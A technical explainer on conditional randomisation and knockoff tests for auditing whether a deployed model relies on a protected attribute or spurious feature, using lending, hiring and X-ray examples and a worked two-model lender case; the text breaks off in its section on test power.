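# Conditional randomisation and knockoff tests for whether a deployed model relies on a protected or spurious feature

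## The problem: showing that a model uses a feature

Auditing a model for feature reliance means finding out whether its output depends on one named characteristic of a case, such as an applicant's sex or race, or the scanner that took an X-ray. Lenders, employers and hospitals all run models that raise this question, usually as black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not the rule connecting them. Statisticians have developed two related methods for testing this. The conditional randomisation test (CRT) replaces the feature with random substitutes and measures whether anything changes. The model-X knockoff method creates synthetic copies of all the features and uses them as controls to screen many features at once. Both methods limit false alarms, provided the auditor knows the distribution of the features.

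The deployed model f is the trained system under audit, which turns inputs X into an output f(X). The named feature is X_j, and X_-j stands for all the other inputs. Y is the true outcome that the model is meant to predict, such as whether a borrower repays.

### A lender, an employer and a hospital

Earnest Operations, an American student-loan company, once scored refinancing applicants partly by the average loan default rate at their college. In a settlement with the company, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such disparities. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million. The alleged disparity came from the college default rate and did not require race to be an input.

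In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California federal lawsuit, job applicants allege that Workday's AI screening tools disadvantage people who are African American, disabled or over forty. In November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group. It argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data they had obtained contained no ages (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The court will hear the motions in March 2027.

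The problem also arises in hospitals, in a form unrelated to discrimination. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained image models on 17,587 hip X-rays. Their fracture detector reached an AUC of 0.78. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random fracture image above a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A second model identified the scanner type from the pixels with an AUC of 1.00. The team then built test sets that matched fracture and non-fracture patients on more and more variables. Matching on age and sex lowered the detector's AUC only to 0.76. Matching on all the patient variables, including body mass index and recent falls, lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, lowered it to 0.52. The detector had been getting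 its accuracy from the circumstances of the patient and the scan. The experiment does not show how much of that came from the scanner in particular, because the last step matched on many hospital variables together.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the exercise on an earlier fracture detector built by another team, and its performance stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer variables to match on. So a visible scanner signature does not prove that a model relies on it. This matters because such signatures are common in current systems. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 models that turn tissue images into numerical summaries. On their main benchmark, a simple classifier could recover the medical centre from every model's summaries, with a balanced accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00. If one centre sends mostly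 malignant samples and another mostly benign ones, a diagnostic model built on these summaries can learn the centre's staining instead of the disease. An auditor still has to determine whether a given diagnostic model has done so.

### Protected attributes, proxies and spurious features

A *protected attribute*, written A, is a personal characteristic that decisions should not depend on, such as sex or race. It may or may not be among the model's inputs. If it is not, the model can still get information about A from a *proxy*, which is a permitted input that contains such information, such as a postcode. Deleting the race column from a dataset therefore does not remove the information about race that proxies contain. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give redlining as the classic case, the practice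 of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods and thereby to the racial groups living in them.

A *spurious feature* correlates with the correct answer in the training data but is not a sound basis for it. The hip scanner is one example. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting such shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions another, the chest drain, which models have used to recognise a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain as treatment, so a model that relies on it detects patients who have already been diagnosed.

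The objection to a spurious feature is that it will fail on new data. A protected attribute can be off limits even when it is a stable predictor. Good accuracy at a new site therefore addresses the concern about spurious features, but it doesn't show that the model avoids using a protected attribute.

### Why an importance score is not enough

The usual way to inspect a black box is to compute an importance score for each input. *Permutation importance* shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant receives some other applicant's value, and records how much worse the model predicts:

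importance of X_j = average error after shuffling X_j − average error before

*Shapley values* come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, with the features added in random order.

If a model ignores an input completely, shuffling that input changes nothing and its permutation importance is zero. Otherwise the auditor gets a number, say 0.013, with no rule for deciding whether it is large enough to act on or whether a new sample of applicants would reproduce it. For this reason, *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) calls Shapley values "descriptive rather than inferential". Researchers can add error bars to the scores. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) separates the uncertainty of a score for one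 fixed model from the extra uncertainty from refitting it, and adds another source, the filling-in of missing values. But error bars only describe how precise the score is, and the score may be measuring the wrong thing.

Correlated features are the main reason to distrust importance scores computed by shuffling one column and leaving the rest alone, because the shuffling creates people who cannot exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the example of children who are retired. No such people appear in the training data, so the model's output for them is arbitrary, but it still counts towards the score. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates against realistic applicants but not against the unrealistic ones that a popular Shapley approximation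 generates, so the resulting explanation looks fair.

Kumar and colleagues also show that the score depends on how the auditor lists the features. Suppose a model's output is driven entirely by a sensitive feature B, with a total effect of 1. If B is the only such feature on the list, its Shapley value is 1. If the list also includes a feature C that always equals B, the version of the Shapley value that respects correlations between features gives all the credit to whichever of the two enters the calculation first, so each gets 0.5 on average. The measured influence of B has halved, even though the model behaves identically on every real applicant.

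Wrongly reporting that a model uses a feature also does harm. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, imagine an oncologist whose treatment model comes with a list of the genes behind each recommendation. Gene activity levels are highly correlated, so a careless method may list genes that the model ignores. The oncologist might then distrust a sound model, or wrongly believe that it had identified cancer-driving genes. They propose treating the list as a set of statistical tests, with a stated limit on its errors.

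### The statistics of an accusation

Suppose a lender's model computes its score from income alone. Rent will still be associated with the score, because people who earn more tend to pay more rent. But among applicants with the same income, knowing the rent doesn't help the auditor predict the score. Score and rent are then *conditionally independent* given income, written f(X) ⊥ rent | income. This means that the distribution of the score given income and rent is the same as its distribution given income alone.

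A model can also use a feature even when average scores are equal across groups. It might subtract ten points from every woman's score in a population where the women who apply earn more than the men, and their higher incomes might raise their average score by the same ten points. Men and women would then have the same average score, but sex would still matter among people with equal incomes. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, state that neither conditional independence nor plain independence implies the other. Comparing group averages therefore cannot settle whether a feature matters once the others are known.

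A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a default claim that the auditor rejects only on strong evidence. In an audit, the null hypothesis is that the named feature carries no information about the outcome once the other variables are known. Rejecting it means different things depending on whether "outcome" is the true event Y or the model's output f(X). The auditor computes a test statistic, which measures how strongly the feature and outcome are associated, and then the *p-value*, the probability of a value at least as large if the null hypothesis were true.

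Suppose the women in a sample score four points below men with the same files, and the p-value is 0.03. If the null hypothesis held, about 3 audits in 100 would show a gap at least that large. This does not mean the model is 97% likely to discriminate, because that probability also depends on how common discriminating models are, which the p-value does not take into account.

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, often 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *type I error*, which here means a false accusation. If the test is valid and the threshold is 0.05, the auditor makes a false accusation at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

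*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. Controlling Type I error does not guarantee power, since a test that never rejects has no false positives and no power. Tests with low but nonzero power are common. In one of his simulations, Salem applied a version of the CRT to ten features, four of which determined the outcome through a nonlinear formula with interactions. The test produced no false positives, but it detected the four features only 40% of the time. An auditor who took non-rejection to mean no dependence would have been wrong about those four features 60% of the time.

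Testing more features creates more chances for error. If a model has 100 inputs and uses 10 of them, a test with a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 0.8 will flag about 8 of the 10 used inputs and about 4.5 of the 90 unused ones. More than a third of the flagged inputs are then false positives, even though each test keeps its 5% false positive rate. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false selections among the selected features, counted as zero when nothing is selected. If a procedure holds the FDR at 10%, the share of wrong selections averages at most 10% over many audits. Knockoffs give this kind of guarantee, but it doesn't identify which selections are wrong.

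### What the auditor can get at

With *logged decisions only*, an auditor has a table of past cases and what the model did with them. The Earnest settlement provides a fair example of a good log. For each applicant, the company must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how the prediction entered the decision, the approval or denial, the price offered and, for loans taken out, the repayment history. The list doesn't include race or sex, so an auditor would have to find those elsewhere. Logs also contain only the combinations of features that real applicants had. When two features nearly always occur together, an auditor has few cases with which to separate their effects.

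*Query access* means the right to run the model on inputs of the auditor's choosing. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, submitting an application twice with only the sex field changed and getting different scores is enough to show that the model depends on that field. Burns and colleagues' tests need query access because they feed the model altered versions of a real case. Query access helps less when the attribute is not an input. A model that receives only postcodes has no race field to change, and an X-ray image has no separate field for the scanner that produced it.

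An auditor with *access to the training data* can fit new models. Dai and colleagues fit one model with the features in question and another with those features replaced by a constant, then compare the two models' errors on fresh data. The comparison shows whether the features help predict the true outcome, but the deployed model is neither of these two models and may have learned something else.

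Outside auditors often get less than a full log. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, summarises a May 2026 order in the Workday case. The magistrate judge held that attorney–client privilege protected Workday's own bias-testing data. She also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it.

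### A lender with two models

A made-up lender, small enough to work through by hand, has 200 loan applicants, 100 in each of two postcodes, Z = 1 and Z = 0. The protected attribute A is either 1 or 0. The probability that A = 1 is 0.9 for an applicant in postcode 1 and 0.1 for an applicant in postcode 0. In the simplest version, the auditor knows both probabilities exactly.

The lender could be running either of two models. Model D uses the protected attribute A directly and ignores the postcode Z. Its score is 0.5 + 0.2A. Model P uses only the postcode and never receives the attribute. Its score is 0.5 + 0.2Z.

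| Postcode | Attribute | Expected number of applicants | Score from Model D | Score from Model P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | A = 1 | 90 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Z = 1 | A = 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Z = 0 | A = 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Z = 0 | A = 0 | 90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two models give the same score to about 180 of the 200 applicants and differ only on the 20 or so whose attribute is unusual for their postcode.

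## Which question is being tested

"The model relies on A" can mean several things, and a test of one may give the auditor no information about the others. The lender's two models, D and P, are simple enough to check directly for each meaning.

In the most literal sense, a model relies on X_j if two inputs that differ only in X_j get different outputs. This *functional dependence* is a property of the model alone, regardless of who applies for loans. Model D depends on A in this sense and Model P does not.

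The *output-level null* is the hypothesis that X_j gives no further information about the model's output once the other inputs are known, written f(X) ⊥ X_j | X_-j. Whether it holds depends on the distribution of applicants as well as the model, because independence is a property of a distribution.

The *label-level null*, Y ⊥ X_j | X_-j, uses the true outcome Y in place of the model's output, so it does not involve the deployed model f.

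Fairness audits add two more hypotheses about a protected attribute A. The first is that the output is independent of A given a list W of features the auditor permits, such as income and repayment history, or f(X) ⊥ A | W. This differs from the output-level null because W may leave out some of the model's inputs, such as the postcode. The second conditions on the true outcome instead, f(X) ⊥ A | Y, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named *equalized odds* in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For a loan model, it requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups among people who repay, and likewise among people who default.

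Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, treat definitions like these as addressing different scientific questions and do not pick one as the correct meaning of "irrelevant". They also include a risk-based definition (dropping the feature doesn't worsen the best achievable predictions) and a causal one (intervening on the feature doesn't change the outcome). They advise against benchmarking two methods against each other unless both target the same kind of irrelevance.

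Suppose that in the lender example the chance of repayment is 0.7 in postcode 1 and 0.5 in postcode 0, regardless of the applicant's attribute. Model P's scores are then exactly right.

| Statement | Model D | Model P |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only A can change the score | True | False |
| Score ⊥ A given postcode (output-level null) | False | True |
| Repayment ⊥ A given postcode (label-level null) | True | True |
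| Score ⊥ A given permitted features, if postcode is not permitted | False | False |
| Score ⊥ A given repayment | False | False |

Only the first two rows separate the models. The two models have similar gaps in group averages. Under Model D the mean score is 0.70 for applicants with A = 1 and 0.50 for the rest, a gap of 0.20. Under Model P the means are 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.52, a gap of 0.16, even though A is not an input to Model P. But within each postcode, the gap is 0.20 for Model D and zero for Model P.

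### Label-level tests and spurious features

In this example, A adds no information about repayment once the auditor knows the postcode, so the label-level null is true. A valid test with a threshold of 0.05 therefore rejects it at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. This holds even if the lender is running Model D, which uses A to score every applicant. Salem states that this null is about the population and "does not depend on any particular predictive model".

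A lender could easily end up with Model D. Overall, 68% of applicants with A = 1 repay, against 52% of the others, so a model that learned to use A instead of the postcode would still be a useful predictor. Its scores would be wrong for the 20 or so applicants whose attribute is unusual for their postcode. For example, someone with A = 1 in postcode 0 gets a score of 0.7 when the true chance of repayment is 0.5. A is a spurious feature here. It adds no information about repayment once the postcode is known, which makes it a bad basis for the score and also makes the label-level null true.

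Using the deployed model to compute the test statistic does not make the test about the model's behaviour. Suppose an auditor measures how well Model D predicts repayment using each applicant's real attribute, then again with attributes redrawn at random according to postcode. Within a postcode, the real attributes are no better at predicting repayment than the redrawn ones, so the test still rejects at most 5% of the time, even though Model D makes all the predictions. To test the model's behaviour, the auditor has to replace Y with f(X) in the null hypothesis.

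Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether a fixed image classifier's output depends on a concept that people can name, for example whether "stick" matters to the prediction "dog" given "tail" and "paws". An older approach fits a linear model that predicts the true labels from the concepts. Teneggi and Sulam point out that this tests whether the labels depend on the concepts, whereas the classifier may have learned spurious correlations of its own.

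Rejecting the label-level null can also mislead. A chest drain is strong evidence of a collapsed lung, so a test with enough data would reject the null for chest drains even if the hospital's model ignored them. A rejection also doesn't show that the feature causes the outcome. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a blood glucose reading that equals 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Breakfast is unrelated to whether a patient has diabetes. But among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because the meal accounts for more of their reading. Breakfast and diabetes are therefore dependent given glucose, and the label-level null is false. A good diagnostic model should use breakfast to correct the glucose reading. It would be a mistake to conclude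 that a big breakfast protects against diabetes, and Martin and Haufe argue that only causal knowledge can rule out that interpretation.

### What the output-level null means for a deterministic model

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. For such a model, the output-level null holds exactly when f is almost surely constant in X_j over the values that occur with each X_-j. ("Almost surely" means with probability 1.)

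When the other inputs are fixed at some value x_-j, the output is a function h(X_j) of X_j alone. If h(X_j) takes a single value with probability 1, learning X_j cannot change a prediction of the output, so the output and the feature are independent given X_-j = x_-j.

For the other direction, suppose that h(X_j) is independent of X_j. Then it is also independent of anything computed from X_j, and that includes h(X_j) itself. So for any set of scores B,

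P(h(X_j) ∈ B) = P(h(X_j) ∈ B and h(X_j) ∈ B) = P(h(X_j) ∈ B)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so the probability that the score is below t is 0 or 1 for every t. The score must therefore take a single value with probability 1. The same argument works for almost every x_-j.

In postcode 1, Model D's score is 0.7 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 with probability 0.1. This score varies, so the output-level null is false. Model P's score there is always 0.7, so the null is true.

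If the output-level null is false, the model must be functionally dependent on X_j, because it gives different outputs for two realistic inputs that differ only in X_j. But a model that responds to X_j only in combinations of inputs that never occur is also functionally dependent on X_j, even though the null is true. Raskutti and colleagues show that, for continuous features, functional dependence does imply that the null is false if the outcome is an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the inputs and X_j can still vary once the other inputs are fixed.

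Burns and colleagues argue that the output-level null is always false for a dense neural network, because the output is a deterministic function of every input and any change to X_j "will numerically alter" it. They conclude that ordinary conditional independence tests are not useful for interpreting such a model, so they test a different hypothesis.

If X_j is an exact copy of another input, it cannot vary while the other inputs stay fixed, so the null is true however dense the network is. For the null to be false, the output must also be fine-grained enough to change when X_j changes. A lender that converts the network's score into "approve" or "decline" will give most applicants the same decision after a small change in one input.

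For raw scores and features that do vary, though, Burns and colleagues are right in practice, which limits what an auditor can conclude from a rejection. Suppose a network computes Model P's score and then adds 0.0001 if A = 1. The null is false, and because the log contains exact scores, an auditor can read each applicant's attribute from the fourth decimal place. A test could provide overwhelming evidence against the null even if A had never affected a lending decision.

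### What one pair of queries can prove

An auditor who can query a deterministic model may not need statistics, because one pair of inputs that differ only in A proves functional dependence if their scores differ. For example, Model D's score for an applicant in postcode 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.5 when A changes from 1 to 0. Equal scores would prove only that A makes no difference for that applicant.

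Direct queries are also more reliable for this purpose than popular importance scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline average, and if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a reference input.

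They proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, no rule based on these scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at deciding whether the output responds to small changes in a feature. Two models can have identical scores but behave in opposite ways near a given case, because the scores also depend on how the models behave far from it. This is a worst-case result, but they also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. For spurious features, they recommend the brute-force method of changing the feature and rerunning the model many times.

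A pair of queries is not enough in several situations. For example, the auditor may have only logs, or the model may have no field for the attribute, as with Model P.

Random outputs also make reliance harder to detect. Suppose the lender approves each applicant at random, using Model D's score as the probability of approval. If the auditor submits the same applicant twice with A = 1, the two decisions differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the auditor changes A between the submissions, they differ 50% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). One pair with different decisions is therefore almost no evidence that the model relies on A. The auditor needs many submissions with each value of A and a test that compares the two distributions of decisions.

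The auditor also can't tell from a single pair how often the feature matters, or by how much, among the people who actually apply. A model may have a thousand inputs, and testing each with one pair of queries will flag nearly all of them if the model is a dense network with a numerical score. If the model's outputs are random, some of the flags will be false alarms, so the auditor needs a screening method that limits their share.

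### When the proxy is perfect

Now change the lender example so that everyone in postcode 1 has A = 1 and everyone in postcode 0 has A = 0. Models D and P then give identical scores to every real applicant:

| Applicant | Does this applicant occur? | Model D | Model P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1, A = 1 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Z = 0, A = 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z = 1, A = 0 | No | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Z = 0, A = 1 | No | 0.7 | 0.5 |

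Logs of Model D's and Model P's decisions have the same distribution, so any test that uses only the log rejects equally often for both, however much data it has. The output-level null is true even for Model D, because A, and therefore the score, is constant within each postcode. A valid test at the 5% threshold will reject this null at most 5% of the time, even though Model D computes its score only from A. Swapping A alone distinguishes the two models, as the last two rows of the table show.

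Raskutti and colleagues give a similar example in which the output is the average of two identical features. Each feature is irrelevant given the other, yet the function depends on both, since f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit for fairness tests that use only the joint distribution of the outcome, the attribute and the prediction. They constructed two scenarios that no such test can tell apart, although people would intuitively judge their fairness differently. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) points out that the features also have the same distribution in both scenarios, so adding them to the test doesn't help.

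Real proxies are rarely perfect, but a strong one causes a milder version of the same problem. In the original example, about 20 of the 200 applicants had an attribute unusual for their postcode, and they provided all the evidence for telling D from P. If the postcode matched the attribute for 99% of people, only about two applicants would provide it. Raskutti and colleagues tested how this affects different methods by simulating pairs of nearly identical features, with both features in each pair included in the formula for the outcome. Permutation importance and Integrated Gradients, which probe the function itself, assigned high importance to the near-copies, while knockoffs assigned them less.

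### Observational and interventional replacement

With a perfect proxy, swapping A creates a combination of features that no real applicant has. Researchers have long debated whether this is legitimate, mostly in work on Shapley values, which require filling in the features that have not yet been added. *Observational* (or conditional) replacement draws the missing values from their distribution given the known features. *Interventional* (or marginal) replacement draws them from the whole population, regardless of those features. In the original lender example, with the 0.9 and 0.1 probabilities, an applicant in postcode 1 gets a replacement of A = 1 with probability 0.9 under the observational rule and 0.5 under the interventional one. The conditional randomisation test uses observational replacement.

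Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for intervening on a model's inputs. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the things those inputs represent. To learn what one input does, the auditor should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. Observational replacement doesn't do this, so it can attribute relevance to a feature that the model ignores.

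In the lender example, an applicant with Z = 1 and A = 1 has a score of 0.7, which is 0.10 above the average. Under Model D, interventional Shapley values assign the whole 0.10 to A. Observational Shapley values assign 0.06 to A and 0.04 to the postcode. Model D does not use the postcode, but the postcode gets a share because it helps to predict A. Under Model P, observational values assign 0.06 to the postcode and 0.04 to A, even though A is not an input to the model.

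Kumar and colleagues call the disagreement over whether that 0.04 is a mistake the "indirect influence" debate. One view is that it is plainly wrong, because changing A would not change the score. The other is that it is useful, because it alerts the auditor that the model is using a proxy for A. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) observed the same effect in a mortality model that they trained on American health survey data without body mass index, where observational Shapley values still gave body mass index some of the credit. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help to detect reliance on a sensitive feature a developer had deliberately left out.

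With observational replacement, a Shapley value can credit a feature that the model ignores, because it averages over stages at which the other features are still missing. The output-level null conditions on all the other inputs at once, so Model P satisfies it and a valid test rarely flags A. Observational replacement leads to the opposite error in a conditional test, which can miss a feature that the model uses.

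The main objection to interventional replacement is that it produces unrealistic inputs, as shuffling a column does, and that the model's output on such inputs is arbitrary. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a fifteen-year-old with a driving licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third without regard to the others almost always breaks that relation. Burns and colleagues want replacement inputs that could occur in the data.

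Rozenfeld nevertheless prefers interventional replacement. He regards unrealistic inputs as a practical problem that auditors can often reduce, but observational replacement as unsound in principle because it treats correlation as causation. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) goes further, arguing that behaviour on unrealistic inputs is not an error because it is part of what an interventional measure is defined to capture.

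The right question for an audit depends on what the rule forbids. If the lender must not use A at all, a score that changes when only A is changed proves a breach, even if the altered applicant could not exist. If the complaint is that the lender treated real applicants differently, a changed score for an impossible applicant is irrelevant, because no such person applied.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because observational replacement also has a serious drawback. The auditor must model how the features relate to one another, and exact Shapley values for d features require 2^d different distributions, which is more than a million for 20 features. A conditional test of a single feature requires only one of these, the distribution of X_j given the other features, but that distribution must be correct.

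Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two methods depends on the purpose. In their first experiment, they trained a loan default model on data from LendingClub, an online lender, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average to lower their predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with interventional rankings than with observational ones. In the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. Observational rankings recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

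The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In a model of this kind, a feature's interventional score is exactly the amount by which the predicted log odds change when that feature is set to its average, so the interventional ranking was almost certain to do best. The experiment does illustrate the right question for a rejected applicant, who wants to know what the bank's model will do. A biologist wants to know about the genes rather than one particular model.

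Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, illustrate this with the same formula in two settings. In the first, a court's model predicts reoffending from past offences alone, which correlate with race, and the convict should learn that race is not in the formula. In the second, a hospital's model predicts heart attacks from heart rate alone, which correlates with obesity. Here the patient should learn about obesity, since losing weight could lower the heart rate and so the predicted risk. Michiels et al. propose splitting the observational Shapley value into a direct part and a part that comes through correlated features, and reporting both. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a similar division and shows that, for linear models, interventional replacement leaves only the direct part.

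The disagreement continues in current work. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) repeats that the choice depends on the purpose, uses interventional replacement by default and examines observational replacement separately. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) studies how analysts use Shapley explanations in high-stakes settings. The analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws each missing feature independently of all the others, although that version worsens the problem of unrealistic inputs.

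## The conditional randomisation test, step by step

The conditional randomisation test compares the real data with many copies in which only the named feature has changed. Candès, Fan and colleagues proposed it in *Panning for Gold* (2016) for identifying the variables that matter to an outcome, such as the genes that influence a disease. An auditor can also use a model's score as the outcome. Both uses require a table of cases and the distribution of X_j given X_-j. For the lender, this distribution gives A = 1 a probability of 0.9 in postcode 1 and 0.1 in postcode 0.

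The test has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic T, which can be any number computed from the whole table that tends to be large when X_j and the outcome go together. Compute it on the real data.
2. For each case, draw a new value of X_j from its distribution given that case's X_-j, without looking at the outcome. Leave everything else in the table as it was.
3. Compute T on the altered table. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K redrawn statistics.
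4. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of redrawn statistics at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1)

The outcome stays fixed in step 2 even if it is a model's score. An applicant who scored 0.7 keeps that score whatever attribute the redraw assigns. The auditor can therefore use logged decisions without running the model again.

### Why the test is valid

If the null hypothesis is true, the outcome carries no information about X_j among cases with the same X_-j. The real values of X_j therefore follow the same distribution as the redrawn ones, even once the auditor knows the outcomes. The real column and the K redrawn columns are then K + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so they are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability.

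The auditor computes T in the same way from every column, so the K + 1 statistics are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the real statistic is equally likely to be the largest, the second largest or any other rank. With K = 99 and a threshold of 0.05, the auditor rejects when the real statistic is among the top 5 of 100, which happens 5% of the time. Ties raise the p-value, so they can only make false accusations rarer. For every threshold α,

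P(p ≤ α) ≤ α when the null hypothesis is true.

This argument works for any statistic, any relationship between the features and the outcome, and any number of cases. T could be a correlation, a regression coefficient or the error of a neural network. A poor choice of T reduces power but does not cause extra false positives. But the guarantee requires redraws from the correct distribution, which auditors usually have to estimate.

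The auditor must also treat the real column exactly like the redrawn ones. Someone who tries twenty statistics and reports the one with the smallest p-value has broken this rule. It is easier to break the rule accidentally, by computing T with a model trained on the same cases. A flexible model may have fitted chance associations between the real values of X_j and the outcomes, in which case it will predict better with the real column than with the redrawn ones even if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor can prevent this by retraining the model for every redraw or by testing it on cases not used to train it.

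### Why ordinary shuffling fails

An ordinary permutation test shuffles the X_j column, as permutation importance does. Shuffling breaks any link between X_j and the outcome, but also the link between X_j and the other features, so a small p-value could come from either link.

Model P, which scores applicants by postcode alone, shows the problem. Let T be the total score of the applicants with A = 1, or Σ A_i f_i, where f_i is applicant i's score. In expectation, 90 of these applicants score 0.7 and 10 score 0.5, so T = 68. Shuffling A leaves about half the applicants in each postcode with A = 1, so the shuffled values of T average 60, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The original T is 11 standard deviations above that average, so the permutation test rejects, even though A is not an input to Model P.

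The conditional test assigns A = 1 to about 90% of people in postcode 1 and 10% of those in postcode 0 in every redraw. The statistics from these redraws average 68, the same as the statistic from the real data. The permutation test correctly detects that A and the score are associated overall, but it doesn't test whether they are associated among people with the same postcode. Candès and colleagues note that the two tests are nearly the same when X_j is independent of the other features.

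### The added 1

The 1 in the p-value formula counts the real data as one of the K + 1 draws. Suppose an auditor leaves it out and divides by K, with K = 1,000 and a threshold of 0.05. The auditor then rejects whenever at most 50 redrawn statistics reach the real one. This means the real statistic is in the top 51 of 1,001, which has a probability of 51/1001, or about 5.09%, under the null hypothesis. With the 1 included, the probability of rejecting is 50/1001, just under 5%.

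The difference is larger for small thresholds. When the null hypothesis is true, no redrawn statistic reaches the real one in about one of every 1,001 audits. The uncorrected formula then gives p = 0, while the corrected formula gives p = 1/1001. An auditor who tests 100 features and requires p ≤ 0.0005 for each would make false accusations twice as often as intended with the uncorrected formula.

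With K redraws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so the auditor needs enough redraws to get below the threshold. Sudarshan's *On deep learning tools for scientific discovery in healthcare* (2022) gives the example of a threshold of 0.01, for which 100 redraws are enough because the p-value can be as low as 1/101.

### One dataset, two statistics

Suppose the lender runs Model D, whose score is 0.5 + 0.2A. The auditor tests whether the score is independent of A given the postcode, again using T = Σ A_i f_i. If the numbers of applicants equal their expected values, 100 people have A = 1 and each scores 0.7, so the real value of T is 70.

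The scores in postcode 1 add up to 68, and each applicant there gets A = 1 with probability 0.9 in a redraw. The scores in postcode 0 add up to 52, and the probability there is 0.1. The average of T over redraws is therefore 0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 52 = 66.4. Each redrawn attribute has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the squared scores add up to 74, so the standard deviation of T is √(0.09 × 74) = 2.58. The real value of T is 1.4 standard deviations above the average, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. The auditor does not reject, although Model D computes its scores from A alone.

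A better statistic first centres both variables within each postcode:

T = Σ (A_i − probability that A = 1 in i's postcode) × (f_i − average score in i's postcode)

The average scores are 0.68 in postcode 1 and 0.52 in postcode 0. Each of the 180 applicants with the usual attribute for their postcode contributes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Each of the 20 with the unusual attribute contributes 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162. The total is 3.6, and 90% of it comes from those 20 applicants.

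| Statistic | Real value | Average of redraws | Standard deviation of redraws | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ A_i f_i | 70 | 66.4 | 2.58 | 1.4 |
| Both variables centred | 3.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 14 |

With 999 redraws, the centred statistic will almost certainly give the smallest possible p-value, 0.001. The data, null hypothesis and redraws are the same as before, and so is the gap of 3.6 between the real value and the average, but the noise is a tenth as large. The number of applicants assigned A = 1 varies between redraws, and each adds about 0.6 to the first statistic whether or not the attribute affects the score. This variation accounts for 99% of that statistic's variance, and centring removes it.

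In repeated samples of 200 applicants, the test would reject about 40% of the time with the first statistic and almost always with the second. Both tests are valid. A report that an audit "found no evidence" of reliance therefore means little unless it also names the statistic.

### The most powerful statistic

Katsevich and Ramdas (2022) showed in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X* that no valid test has more power than the conditional randomisation test with the likelihood as its statistic, if the likelihood is computed from the correct model of how the outcome depends on the features. The likelihood is the probability (or density) of the recorded outcomes given the features under that model.

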